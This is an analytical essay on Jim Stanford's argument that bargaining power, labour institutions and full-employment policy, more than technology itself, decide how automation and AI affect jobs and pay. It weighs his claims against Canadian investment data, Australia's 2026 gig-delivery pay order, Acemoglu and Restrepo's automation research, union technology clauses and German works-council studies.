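# Jim Stanford on how bargaining power and policy shape what technology does to workers

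## Stanford's argument: technology does not decide what happens to workers

Jim Stanford is a Canadian labour economist who writes about how new technology affects workers. He spent more than 20 years at Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, and its predecessor. He then became director of the Centre for Future Work, a research institute that opened in Australia in 2016 and in Canada in 2020. The centre calls its research progressive, and Stanford writes as an advocate for workers as well as an economist.

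Stanford mainly argues against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and fixes the social and economic results. Both people who expect robots to bring mass unemployment and people who expect them to bring a life of leisure hold this view. Stanford thinks both groups leave out bargaining power, the ability of workers or employers to get better terms, which depends on what each side can do if they reach no deal. For example, a welder with two other job offers can turn down a pay cut, but one in a town with a single employer and a queue of applicants probably can't. Unions change these alternatives because an employer can replace one worker more easily than all of them at once. They also write what they win into a collective agreement, a binding contract on pay and working conditions. The state of the economy changes the alternatives too, because employers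 have to compete for workers under full employment, when nearly everyone who wants work can find it.

### The steps of the argument

In *The future of work* (2019), Stanford drew five "contrarian" conclusions from several years of studying labour markets. He expanded them in *Thinking Twice About Technology* (2020), which he wrote for a series on skills from the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank.

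Stanford first argues that engineers solve the problems of whoever pays them. A supermarket chain that funds research to cut its wage bill is more likely to get a self-service checkout than a device that makes a cashier's shift less tiring. Employers then choose how to use the technology they have bought. Stanford's favourite example is ride-hailing. The booking software doesn't require drivers to be independent contractors. It would work just as well for a taxi company with drivers on its payroll, and most taxi companies now have something similar.

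Stanford argues that institutions then divide the costs and gains. The institutions he means are unions, labour law, social programmes, and the government decisions on spending and interest rates that set the level of demand in the economy. He points to the 1950s through the 1970s, when productivity grew faster than it has since, but unemployment was low and real wages rose quickly. If labour-saving technology caused insecurity by itself, those decades should have been worse for workers than the present.

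That comparison is evidence against the crudest form of technological determinism, but it doesn't show that all technologies have similar effects. Stanford concedes this when he gives mass production's need for a regular, disciplined workforce as one of several reasons steady full-time jobs spread in the twentieth century. He is also unsure how much emphasis to put on power relative to production. According to the summary of the Public Policy Forum paper, employers use technology to change power balances "as much as" the nature of production, but the introduction says "much more than". The milder version is easier to defend because it allows for technology altering what workers and employers can get, and requires only that other things matter too.

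### An example: output per hour rises by 25%

The same new equipment can lead to fewer jobs, shorter hours or higher output. In a hypothetical workplace, 100 people each work 40 hours a week and together make 4,000 units, one per hour of work. New equipment raises labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, by 25%. Each hour now yields 1.25 units, so 4,000 units take 4,000 ÷ 1.25 = 3,200 hours. The firm can get those hours from 80 people working 40 hours each or 100 people working 32, or it can keep all 100 people on 40 hours and make 5,000 units.

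To see who gains, suppose each unit brings in $40 after the cost of materials, pay starts at $30 an hour, and the equipment is (unrealistically) free.

| What the firm does | Units | Weekly pay per worker | Total wages | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new equipment | 4,000 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| 80 people at 40 hours, same hourly pay | 4,000 | $1,200 | $96,000 | $64,000 |
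| 100 people at 32 hours, same hourly pay | 4,000 | $960 | $96,000 | $64,000 |
| 100 people at 32 hours, same weekly pay | 4,000 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| 100 people at 40 hours, same hourly pay | 5,000 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| 100 people at 40 hours, hourly pay up 25% | 5,000 | $1,500 | $150,000 | $50,000 |

Output per hour is the same in every row after the first. With no union and plenty of job-seekers, the employer can dismiss 20 people and keep an extra $24,000 a week. A union might bargain for the shorter week at full pay, so that workers take the whole gain as free time. Or it might bargain for the 25% pay rise with the larger output, which keeps wages at 75% of the firm's income. Labour law can make retraining more attractive by requiring notice periods and severance pay, which make dismissal slower and more expensive.

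The outcome also depends on demand. The extra 1,000 units are worth making only if customers buy them, and if the firm has to cut its price to $32 to sell them, customers get the entire gain. Demand elsewhere in the economy determines how much displacement harms workers. (Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines or software, whatever happens to total employment.) Under full employment the 20 people find other work, but in a slump they join the other job seekers, and the 80 who stayed have less bargaining power in the next pay round.

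Stanford's talk of choice can hide the pressure of competition. Suppose a rival firm buys the same equipment, dismisses 20 people and cuts its price to $34. It still clears $40,000 a week. The firm that granted the 32-hour week at full pay must match the price, and then clears only $16,000. A single employer may therefore have little freedom to share the gains, and a single union may not be able to make it do so for long. This is a reason to look, as Stanford does, to law and economic policy that bind every firm in an industry.

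### Cheap discipline and cheap labour

Stanford thinks digital monitoring holds wages down without changing production at all. Cameras, location tracking and performance-scoring software have made it very cheap to watch workers and punish those who fall behind. He describes this as a "stick" that leaves employers with less need for the "carrot" of good pay, promotion and job security.

Stanford gives no formula, but economists have a standard one for this reasoning, the efficiency-wage model. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *b* what a worker could expect after losing the job, *e* the amount that would compensate the worker for making a proper effort, and *p* the chance that the employer catches and dismisses a slacker. A worker who makes the effort gets *w* − *e*, and one who slacks can expect (1 − *p*)*w* + *pb*, so the worker makes the effort only if the wage is at least *b* + *e*/*p*. If *b*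 is $20, *e* is $2 and the chance of detection is one in five, the employer has to pay $30. If software raises that chance to one in two, the employer has to pay only $24. Higher unemployment also reduces the wage the employer needs to offer, because it makes another job harder to find and so lowers *b*.

So the mechanism is coherent, at least where neither a union nor a legal minimum stops the wage from falling, but it is unclear whether it explains much of the wage stagnation of the 2010s. Stanford first said he believed it did. A year later he stated it as fact, citing a news item headlined with an expert's opinion and a website's list of 62 problems that employees face, which is thin support for a claim about many countries. David Peetz, Stanford's colleague at the Centre for Future Work, lists 16 developments that have affected or reflected the power of Australian workers over half a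 century in *Contractual distancing, insecure work and the law* (Peetz, 2026). Fourteen of them point to workers losing power, including falling union membership and more contracting out, but none of the 16 is digital monitoring.

Stanford's other mechanism starts from unemployment. When many people are desperate for work, firms find profitable ways to use them that would make no sense if labour were expensive. His examples include handing out flyers, walking dogs, delivering fast food and phoning strangers at dinnertime. Cheap labour also weakens the reason to automate. For example, a machine that does the work of four people might cost $100,000 a year to finance and run. If the workers cost $22,000 a year each, the firm saves money by keeping them. At $30,000 each, the machine is cheaper. Stanford himself draws a looser link between cheap jobs and machinery. In 2019 he wrote that the growth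 of low-grade jobs explains why Canadian production uses less equipment relative to labour than it did. The Public Policy Forum paper instead calls the spread of menial jobs one consequence of weak business investment, which he blames on firms that spend their profits on dividends, share buybacks and executive pay.

If expensive labour gives firms a reason to buy machines, better bargaining power can mean more automation. Stanford does not object to automation itself. He would be glad to see dull and dangerous driving jobs disappear, provided the drivers could move to something better. That condition matters because high wages without full employment would give firms a reason to buy the machine and leave the four workers with nowhere to go.

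### Gig work as the historical case

Precarious work is work with insecure hours, income or legal protection. Stanford says that digital platforms, whose apps hand out deliveries or car rides one at a time, have relabelled a much older kind of precarious work, though many people regard app-based work as a product of the smartphone. He identifies four features of platform jobs: firms call on workers only when there is immediate demand, workers earn by the piece, they supply their own equipment, and an intermediary takes a cut of each transaction. All four existed long ago. Gangmasters hired out farm labourers in the eighteenth century, women made goods at home under the "putting-out" system of the nineteenth, and dockers and miners turned up each morning hoping for a day's work.

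Steady jobs with regular hours became the norm only in the twentieth century. Stanford attributes this to mass production, but also to very low unemployment, which gave employers a reason to keep staff, and to stronger unions and regulators who enforced minimum wages and paid holidays. As those supports weakened, irregular work came back. He accepts that apps helped on-demand work spread quickly, but argues that they could not have done so without a pool of underemployed people and regulators willing to let it happen.

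Riley (2026), in *New Rules for Fair Work in the Gig Economy*, calculated what an Australian platform would owe a food-delivery rider who was an employee instead of a contractor. The basic rate in the relevant industry award (a legally binding set of minimum terms) was A$25.65 an hour. Weekend work paid double, and a weekend shift had to be paid for at least four hours. A platform that wanted a rider only from eight to nine on a Saturday evening would therefore owe A$205.20. A contractor had no guaranteed minimum, which probably explains the platforms' choice of contract better than phone technology does.

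Stanford is less convincing when he says that people take this work only because they have nothing better. Joellen Riley, a law professor, cites a survey for Australia's Transport Workers' Union in which 47.6% of gig workers wanted to be employees. That is a large share, but about half did not say this, and Riley thinks some of them value choosing their hours. Stanford would reply that preferences formed in a poor job market are a bad guide to what people would choose in a good one. He may be right, but this kind of survey can't settle the question.

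### What Australia's platform standards have produced

Australia has since changed the law while the apps have stayed the same, which makes it a useful test of Stanford's argument. In February 2024 its parliament gave the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, the power to set minimum standards for "employee-like" platform workers, who remain contractors. To qualify, workers must meet at least two of three conditions, which closely resemble Stanford's own concerns: low bargaining power, pay no better than an employee's for comparable work, and little authority over how they do the job.

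Progress was slow. The Transport Workers' Union applied for a delivery order in September 2024 and negotiated its terms with Uber Eats and DoorDash, which now dominate the market. The Fair Work Commission's *Minimum standards order and decision made* (2026) announced the resulting interim order, which applies from 17 August 2026 to people who deliver food, drink and groceries through apps. The Straits Times' *Australia sets 'world-leading' minimum pay and insurance rules for gig delivery workers* (2026) reported that about 250,000 people were likely to benefit.

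The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces the order, explains the details in *Rules in the on-demand delivery order*. Until the end of 2026 the minimum is A$31.30 an hour for bicycles and e-bikes, A$31.50 for motorcycles and A$32 for cars, and each rate rises by 50 cents in January 2027. The platform adds up a worker's earnings over a period of up to 21 days and pays the difference if they fall below the minimum. A driver who earned A$270 for nine hours of grocery deliveries by car would be entitled to at least 9 × A$32 = A$288, so the platform would pay another A$18. Platforms must also provide accident insurance, consult workers on major changes and run a forum that includes workers' delegates and a union official. The order does not provide overtime, extra pay for nights or weekends, or paid leave.

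The hourly rates are above the national minimum wage, which Meagher (2026), in *Fair Work Commission wage decision 2026*, gives as A$26.44 from July 2026, but they apply only to "engaged time", from accepting a job to completing it. The Fair Work Ombudsman gives the example of a man who logs in for two and three-quarter hours and makes deliveries for one and a half. If he rides a bicycle and earns exactly the minimum rate for engaged time, he gets A$46.95, or about A$17 for each hour logged in. To match the national minimum wage, he would need to be on a delivery for about 51 minutes of every hour, and he pays for his own bicycle. Some workers earn more by running two apps at once to fill the gaps between jobs. This makes it hard to say which platform should pay for the waiting time, so here the technology did shape what the regulators could sensibly require.

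In 2023, before the law passed, Uber warned of "catastrophic" job losses and of delivery costs rising by up to 85%, and DoorDash warned that average prices would more than triple. The University of Sydney's *From Monday, food delivery workers will get minimum hourly pay* (2026) says such forecasts are unlikely to come true, given that both companies agreed to the terms, though it expects some rise in prices. A less flattering explanation for the companies' consent is that they found the order acceptable because it did not include pay for waiting. Figures on earnings, prices and hours under the order would help to decide between these explanations, but its first weeks were too early to have them.

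The other results are more mixed. Several workers have regained access to their accounts under new rules against unfair "deactivation", and some platforms have changed their procedures. But in April 2026 a member of the tribunal refused to hear one worker's claim because people as well as an algorithm had allocated the work. Peetz reports this with some alarm, since how weak a worker's position is has little to do with how many steps a computer performs. Ride-hailing drivers, Stanford's example, are still waiting for an outcome. The union applied on their behalf in December 2025, and the tribunal scheduled conferences up to December 2026, according to *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia (179V)* (2026), a summary of the case by the legal site FairWork Mate.

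Better measurements exist for another part of the same reforms, which lets the tribunal order equal pay for labour-hire workers, whom an agency employs and rents out to other firms. Using quarterly data from 1994 to 2025, Peetz estimates that the reforms cut employment in labour-hire agencies by a little under a fifth. The study compares employment before and after the reforms but has no unaffected group as a control, so other changes in the economy may explain some of the drop. Still, the fall was especially steep in mining, where firms had saved most by paying agency workers less, as one would expect if employers had been using labour hire to save money.

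### Can machines replace labour "in a general sense"?

Stanford argues that robots and software cannot replace human labour "in a general sense". His premise is that only productive human labour can turn what people take from nature into useful goods and services. In his view, machines merely make that labour more productive, and people have to design, build, install and repair them. The premise comes from the labour theories of value of classical political economy. Most economists today reject it and count machinery as contributing to output in its own right.

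Even if the premise is true, it doesn't determine how many jobs there are or what they pay. In the invented workplace, 4,000 units originally took 4,000 hours. If output per hour rose a hundredfold, they would take 40 hours, which is one person's week. Human labour would still be the only source of value, by Stanford's definition, but 99 of the 100 jobs would be gone. And if a machine can do a task for $5 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same task, regardless of whose labour went into the machine.

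Building and repairing machines can't by itself replace all the hours of work that the machines save. A firm buys labour-saving equipment because it costs less than the labour it saves. If the engineers and technicians earn at least as much per hour as the people they displace, the equipment must take fewer hours to build and maintain than it saves. Total hours will therefore fall unless the firm sells more or people find new kinds of paid work. Stanford also assumes that people will keep designing and repairing the machines, which is a forecast about what machines will be able to do.

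Stanford's better reason for thinking that work won't run out is how much of it needs doing. Children, old people and people with disabilities need care, and somebody has to build new energy systems and public transit. But a need becomes a job only when someone pays for it, and much of what Stanford lists depends on public money. He acknowledged in 2019 that there is "no guarantee" that new jobs will offset the ones technology destroys, and he called for full-employment policy for that reason. The same concession appears in a footnote in the Public Policy Forum paper, with a warning that the disruption could affect an entire generation. His confidence that there will be enough work therefore depends on what governments do about demand, not on the premise about value. His argument about bargaining power doesn't need that premise either.

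## What national statistics show about automation, jobs and pay

Machines could replace Canadian workers on a large scale only if businesses were buying a lot of them. In *Where are the Robots?* (2022), Stanford used nine indicators of research, investment and automation to check whether they were. He found that firms had put less into new technology since about 2000, and concluded that workers were suffering from too little of it. In the Centre for Future Work's press release, *The Robots are NOT Coming* (2022), he told workers to worry less about robots than about "the slow pace of technology adoption by their employers".

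### Canadian firms are buying less machinery

Lowey (2022) gave the report's main figures in *Bring on the robots and create better jobs, report argues*. Machinery investment here means business spending on machinery and equipment.

| Indicator | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Business investment in innovation | 2.3% of GDP at its peak in the early 2000s | 1.8% of GDP |
| Business research and development | One-third of a percentage point of GDP higher in 2000 | Less than half the average of other industrial countries in 2019 |
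| Machinery investment | More than 6% of GDP on average, 1950–2000 | 3% of GDP in 2021 |
| Machinery and equipment per worker | 2014 level | 11% lower |
| Labour productivity growth | More than 1.6% a year in the 1960s and 1970s | 0.8% a year since 2000 |
| World rank in industrial robots per manufacturing worker | 12th in 2015 | 19th in 2020 |

Equipment per worker can fall while firms keep buying equipment, because old machines wear out. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and 50 workers. In a year, ten machines wear out and the factory buys eight, which leaves 98. If it also hires one more worker, the number of machines per worker falls from 2 to about 1.92. According to Stanford's figures, something like this happened nationally after 2014.

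Stanford found no sign that technology had reduced the number of jobs in Canada, but he thought the mix of jobs had worsened. According to the Centre for Future Work's *Canadian Workers Need More Technology, Not Less*, most new work was in health care and education or in private services such as hospitality and retail, where jobs are often insecure and badly paid. Stanford blamed this on employers' failure to invest, but the national figures are also consistent with the reverse, that cheap labour discouraged investment.

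Newer figures also show weak investment in Canada. Statistics Canada (2024) found that investment per worker in 2022 was nearly 20% below its 2014 level, and that real spending on machinery and equipment in early 2024 was 17% below its peak. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Canada's Investment Crisis* (Robson and Bafale, December 2025) reported that capital per member of the workforce was still falling. The institute is generally friendlier to business than Stanford is, so shared politics doesn't explain the agreement. Robson and Bafale cite an estimate that growth in capital per worker accounted for about 90% of Canada's labour productivity growth from 2000 to 2019. If so, the country has been losing its main source of productivity growth. *Underinvestment in Capital Equipment Hinders Canadian Productivity Growth* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, reports that labour productivity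 rose just 10% over the previous decade, or a little under 1% a year.

Statistics Canada attributes the fall in investment per worker since 2014 partly to spending cuts after the oil price shock of the mid-2010s. When an oil company in Alberta cancels a drilling rig, national machinery per worker falls, but a car plant in Ontario has as many robots as before. Still, oil can't be the whole explanation, because machinery investment had been falling as a share of GDP since the turn of the century.

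The robot ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country's rank falls when others add robots faster. Canada may well have had more robots per worker in 2020 than in 2015. Stanford reported that installation was slowing, not that it had stopped. Statistics Canada (2024) concluded that only a small fraction of the Canadian economy had used robots or saw potential in them, which makes it hard to blame robots for insecurity across the whole labour market. But robot counts and machinery investment are a better guide to industrial automation than to AI, because they would miss a firm that pays a monthly fee for AI software and then needs fewer staff.

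### Why investment and jobs rise together

Stanford has also charted machinery investment against employment growth, and the two rise together. This fits his view that machines don't threaten the total number of jobs, but it can't show that investment creates jobs, because a boom raises both. Suppose a bakery gets so many new orders that it would need four more bakers with its old oven. It buys a better oven and hires two instead. The oven reduced hiring by two, but the chart would show the investment alongside two new jobs. To measure how equipment affects employment, an economist would need to study firms that bought it for reasons unrelated to their orders, such as a tax break that only some firms could claim.

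Stanford's point about business taxes has a similar weakness. Machinery investment began its long decline as governments started to cut corporate taxes, eventually reducing the combined federal and provincial rate by more than a third. The cuts clearly didn't bring an investment boom, but timing alone can't show how much firms would have invested without them.

National employment totals can also hide displacement in particular occupations. If 10,000 bank clerks lose their jobs while hospitals hire 12,000 nurses and porters, total employment rises by 2,000, though few of the clerks can quickly become nurses.

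*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) reproduces a calculation of how much American employment shifted between occupations in different decades. Bivens and Zipperer are economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank with close ties to unions. The calculation sorts jobs into 250 occupations, adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment over a decade, whether up or down, and halves the total to avoid counting every shift twice. If clerks went from 20% to 15% of all jobs and carers from 10% to 15%, the result would be 5%. The actual figure was about 13% in both the 1940s and the 1970s. It was 6.3% in the 2000s and stayed at about that pace from 2010 to 2015.

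This is good evidence that computers and the internet had not set off an unusual upheaval in the kinds of work Americans did, but it doesn't show what happened to individual workers. A clerk who retires and one who ends up stacking shelves have the same effect on clerks' share of employment, and one who keeps the job at lower pay doesn't change it. Bivens and Zipperer also cite an estimate that a 1% rise in productivity in one sector cuts employment there by 0.1% on average, while lower prices and extra spending create more jobs than that elsewhere, though mostly not for the people who lost out.

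### Productivity and pay since the Second World War

Stanford's evidence on pay is the contrast between the postwar decades, when productivity and wages rose together, and the period since. In his Public Policy Forum paper, he put Canadian labour productivity growth at 1.3% a year from 1960 to 2000 and 0.6% from 2000 to 2018. Growth did slow, but the first period is an awkward choice because it includes the 1980s and 1990s, when by his own account policy had already turned against workers.

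The American economist Dean Baker (2026) points out in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* that US productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973. At that rate output per hour more than doubles over the period, yet there was no mass unemployment and most people's wages rose quickly. About a third of private-sector workers were in unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6% today. The minimum wage also rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968, when unemployment was under 4%.

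Baker calculates that the US minimum wage would now be close to $28 an hour if it had kept up with productivity. That is more than the median worker earns, which shows how far policy has moved. The figure is less useful for predicting what would happen if Congress set such a minimum now, because the experience of the 1960s doesn't show how employers would react to a law that raised pay for more than half the workforce at once.

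The late 1990s are a better test than the postwar boom because American unions were already weak by then. The Economic Policy Institute puts US labour productivity growth at 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2002, the same as in 1947–73, and growth in the capital stock at 5.1%, the fastest of any period it lists. Businesses were adopting the internet, unemployment fell very low, and most workers got healthy pay rises. So rapid technological change and rising wages can coexist without strong unions, at least during a boom. This supports Stanford's argument about full employment, but it also suggests that falling union membership is a less complete explanation for weak pay at other times.

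Bivens and Zipperer think three policy changes held down American pay after 1979. Governments failed to protect the right to organise against hostile employers, let the minimum wage lag and tolerated high unemployment for long periods. Only the wages of the best-paid tenth of workers grew at close to the rate of productivity. Bivens (2024), in *Inequality and Technology*, adds that the rise in inequality came overwhelmingly from the labour market, before taxes and benefits. This makes it reasonable to look for the cause in how employers set pay.

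Other countries provide a partial check, because they had access to much the same technology. The employment rate of Americans with a high school education but no degree fell sharply after 2000. Bivens and Zipperer found no comparable fall in the other G7 countries, and the rate rose in Germany and Britain. *GAGI* (2026), a paper that proposes an inequality-adjusted measure of national income, reports that Sweden and Denmark have 343 and 274 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, the fifth- and seventh-highest densities in the world, and the lowest income inequality in the OECD. Collective agreements cover 88% of workers in Sweden and 82% in Denmark, compared with 9% in the United States.

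These cases suggest that robots don't always produce high inequality. But collective bargaining may not explain the whole difference, because the Nordic countries also replace more than 60% of a lost wage with unemployment benefits, against 38% in the US, and they differ in many other ways. Canada also casts doubt on that explanation. Baker notes that its unions declined far less than American ones, yet Stanford still finds stagnant and increasingly unequal incomes there.

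### The case that automation widened the pay gap

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give technology a much larger role. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they found that 50–70% of the changes in pay differences between groups of US workers over four decades came from relative wage declines among groups who specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This doesn't mean that automation caused 50–70% of all inequality, or of the gap between average pay and productivity.

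They sort workers into about 500 groups by sex, age, education and ethnic background. They estimate how much automation reduced labour's share of income in each industry, then work out how much each group depended on routine work in the industries where this happened. Finally, they compare each group's exposure with its wage growth from 1980 to 2016.

As a simplified example, suppose one group earned 40% of its wages from routine work in car-making, and automation took over a fifth of that work. The group would have lost 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of its tasks. A group that earned only 5% of its wages from that work would have lost 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wages consistently grew more slowly in groups that lost more tasks, which suggests that automation accounts for much of the change in relative pay. The pattern held up when they allowed for falling union membership and the growing market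 power of firms.

Their work also exposes a gap in an argument used by both Stanford and Bivens and Zipperer, that technology is not to blame because productivity has grown slowly. Suppose a machine does a job for $29 an hour that a worker did for $30. The employer saves about 3%, so productivity hardly moves, but the worker has lost a $30 job. Enough machines like this could widen pay gaps a good deal with little effect on the productivity figures, so the kind of technology matters as well as the pace of change.

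Bivens and Zipperer mostly criticize an older theory, that computers raised inequality by increasing demand for graduates. They point out that the pay gap between graduates and other workers grew little after 2000 and hardly at all after 2010, although computers kept spreading. This is weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Restrepo, because their measure depends on the tasks and industries a group worked in as well as its education.

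A more serious objection is that the conclusion depends on how one thinks wages are set. Economists who blame technology usually assume that employers compete for workers on roughly equal terms, so if a group's pay falls, demand for its work must have fallen. But if employers have power over wages, pay can fall with no change in demand. Labour's share of an industry's income may shrink because employers installed robots or because a union lost a strike, and sometimes both happen in the same years. Acemoglu and Restrepo's check for union membership helps, but membership is a crude measure of bargaining power, since a union can keep every member and still accept a pay cut because the employer threatens to close the plant.

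Comparing groups also can't detect anything that affects all of them equally. If high unemployment cut everyone's pay by 10% and automation cut some groups' pay by a further 10%, the comparison would show only the loss from automation. The institutional economists use national trends, which can show that average pay fell behind productivity but can't separate the effects of unions, the minimum wage, trade and technology, because all of them changed over the same decades. Both sides could therefore be largely right about what they measure.

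Acemoglu and Restrepo have since included bargaining power in their own account. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, reports their estimate that automation caused 52% of the growth in US income inequality from 1980 to 2016. They attribute about 10 of those percentage points to firms replacing workers who earned more than comparable people elsewhere, and estimate that this targeting cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation.

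Suppose a union has won welders $40 an hour when people with similar qualifications earn $30 in other jobs. The employer installs a robot that costs $35 an hour to run, and the welders move to $30 jobs. The employer saves $5 an hour but spends $35 to replace work that other firms could get for $30. An economist who studies automation would attribute the welders' $10 loss to the robot, and one who studies institutions would attribute it to the loss of the union's protection. Both would be counting the same $10, so the shares of inequality due to automation and to weaker bargaining power don't have to add up to 100%. The welders had enough power to raise their wages but not enough to influence how their employer used the robot, and national statistics on pay and union membership don't measure that second kind of power.

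## What unions have negotiated, and the policies Stanford proposes

Collective agreements are a better place to look for workers' influence over how employers use machines. For the Centre for Future Work's *Bargaining Tech* (2021), Stanford and Kathy Bennett collected 350 clauses on how employers introduce or use new technology. In a talk of the same title to Unifor's transport workers, Stanford (2023) said they had surveyed 40 Canadian unions and searched industrial-relations databases and earlier studies. They sorted the clauses into 12 themes.

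### How technology clauses work

A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union before it brings in new technology. If a hospital announces in January that software will take over medical transcription in July, the union has six months to find the transcribers other jobs there. It would have far fewer options if it found out in July.

The definition of technological change in a union agreement affects which changes the employer must disclose. Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, reproduces a 2023 Unifor agreement whose definition includes software and modifications to existing equipment, even if they affect only one employee. This breadth is useful because AI often arrives as an update to a program the office already has. If the clause mentioned only new machines, the employer could argue that it didn't have to tell anyone about the update.

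Retraining and redeployment clauses require the employer to offer displaced workers another job or the training to do one. Job-protection clauses rule out layoffs or make them expensive. An employer that owes six months' severance pay, for example, saves nothing in the first six months after replacing a worker. Limits on surveillance might let an employer use cameras for security but not for discipline. Such limits would also weaken the link Stanford draws between cheap monitoring and low pay.

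Some of this protection comes from ordinary provisions on severance, wages and safety that unions negotiated without any particular machine in mind. In its guide *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) tells local branches that there is no single "AI clause" and they should review the whole agreement.

### What the 350 clauses can show

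Stanford and Bennett found no evidence that unions were trying to stop technology. The only ban they found was an employer's. But an agreement contains only what both sides signed, so their collection would not show a ban that a union asked for and didn't get. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour* (2022) helps fill this gap by reviewing what English-speaking Canadian unions publish about automation. It found no union that opposed technological change, though many objected to how employers used it.

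Stanford also reported that no clause tied shorter working hours to new technology. He and Bennett concluded that the issue had largely fallen off the bargaining agenda, and they urged unions to revive it. They may be right about the agenda, but we can't tell from the clauses alone whether unions stopped asking for shorter hours or employers kept refusing.

The collection shows what unions obtained, but not how the clauses affected jobs or pay. Comparing workplaces with and without clauses would be hard to interpret, because a union strong enough to win one might have protected its members anyway. The collection of 350 clauses also doesn't show how common they are, though American figures give a rough idea. Kresge (2025) reviewed over 500 agreements for *Negotiating Tech* and drew provisions from more than 175. In a survey for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers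 from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38% of union members said their contract had at least one provision on those subjects, most often a right to notice.

### Two universities and their AI clauses

In 2026 the University of Toronto planned to save C$20 million by not replacing staff who left. Wexler (2026) reports in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* that more than 6,100 staff prepared to strike over job security, and that AI became more central to the talks over the summer. According to The Canadian Press (2026), 96% of ballots were for a strike mandate.

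The two sides settled at the last minute. Their agreement, which runs until June 2029, strengthens job protection and includes a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises a need to protect employees' data, have human judgement in reviews of employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor how AI affects administrative work. It doesn't stop the university from using AI to do someone's job, and the next chance to negotiate that is nearly three years away.

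Harvard offered one of its unions much less. In its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university rejected the union's proposed language and kept the right to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns at a joint committee, but the memo did not require Harvard to act on them.

### What worker representation did when robots arrived

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues studied 402 local labour markets in Germany from 1994 to 2014. They had no count of the robots in each district, so they estimated each district's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If carmakers employed 10% of a district's workers and added 100 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, the car industry would contribute 10 robots per 1,000 workers (0.1 × 100) to that district's exposure.

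They found no effect on total employment. Each robot was associated with the loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for it. Manufacturing workers in exposed districts became more likely to stay at their original plant, mostly by changing occupations. The main losses fell on young people, who found fewer manufacturing openings and started their careers in services instead.

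The economists then divided the districts by union membership. The increase in workers staying at their plant was twice as large in the more unionised districts, and young people also lost fewer openings there. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, manufacturing in the more unionised districts lost new entrants equal to 0.13% of the district's 1994 employment, compared with 0.42% in the less unionised ones. These results would support Stanford's argument, but the estimates are imprecise. On the more cautious of the paper's two methods, both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. Dauth and colleagues also warn that the districts may differ in ways other than union strength.

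*Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) has better evidence because it follows workers inside particular plants. It studies works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. Employers must consult a council about new technology, and only a labour court can overrule its veto on a dismissal.

The economists matched production workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at plants that had none. They matched workers at plants with and without a council separately, for a total of 17,721 workers at 718 plants. At plants with a council, workers whose employer installed robots were about four percentage points more likely to stay than their counterparts. At plants without one, workers whose employer installed robots were no more likely to stay, and after three years they were about one percentage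 point less likely than their counterparts to have a job anywhere. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those in routine manual jobs, which left their wages about 3.5% higher.

Works councils didn't keep robots out of German plants. Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster after the robots arrived. The share of their workers in training was normally about five percentage points higher than at other plants, and about 15 points higher around the time the robots arrived. In the Centre for Future Work's *Technology can be Shaped to Create Better Jobs* (2021), Stanford said that giving workers a fair say would make technological change "faster, more productive, and fairer". The German results support him on productivity and on fairness to existing staff, but not on speed.

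Where labour was scarce, plants with and without councils kept their staff at similar rates. Employers who would struggle to replace workers already had a reason to keep them. This finding is some of the best support for Stanford's view that full employment protects workers, including those without formal representation.

These results don't show what an ordinary technology clause would do, because a veto on dismissals is much stronger than a right to notice. Plants with councils also tend to be larger and more productive, and matching can only partly correct for that. But Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, also found that union strength mattered. Exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. This fits the milder version of Stanford's argument, in which technology itself can shift bargaining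 power.

### Who protects people who haven't been hired yet?

Findeisen and colleagues included only workers who had been at their plant for at least two years. A rule that protects such workers can shut out newcomers. Suppose new equipment lets a plant with 100 workers run with 80, and its agreement forbids layoffs. If five people leave each year and the plant doesn't replace them, it will get down to 80 in four years without any union member losing a job, but 20 fewer people from outside will be hired. The University of Toronto's plan to leave posts empty would have worked the same way.

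In *Robots and Unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) looked for this pattern in 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. As robots spread, young and less educated workers lost industrial jobs in countries with high union membership, while older workers kept theirs and graduates gained jobs. Where robot numbers rose fastest, the predicted share of under-35s working in industry was almost twice as high in weakly unionised countries as in strongly unionised ones.

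The effects on unemployment were milder. As robots spread, unemployment among the least educated stayed low and roughly constant in strongly unionised countries. It fell from a higher level in weakly unionised countries, so both groups of countries ended up with similar rates. Many of the young people who did not get factory jobs probably found other work or stayed in education.

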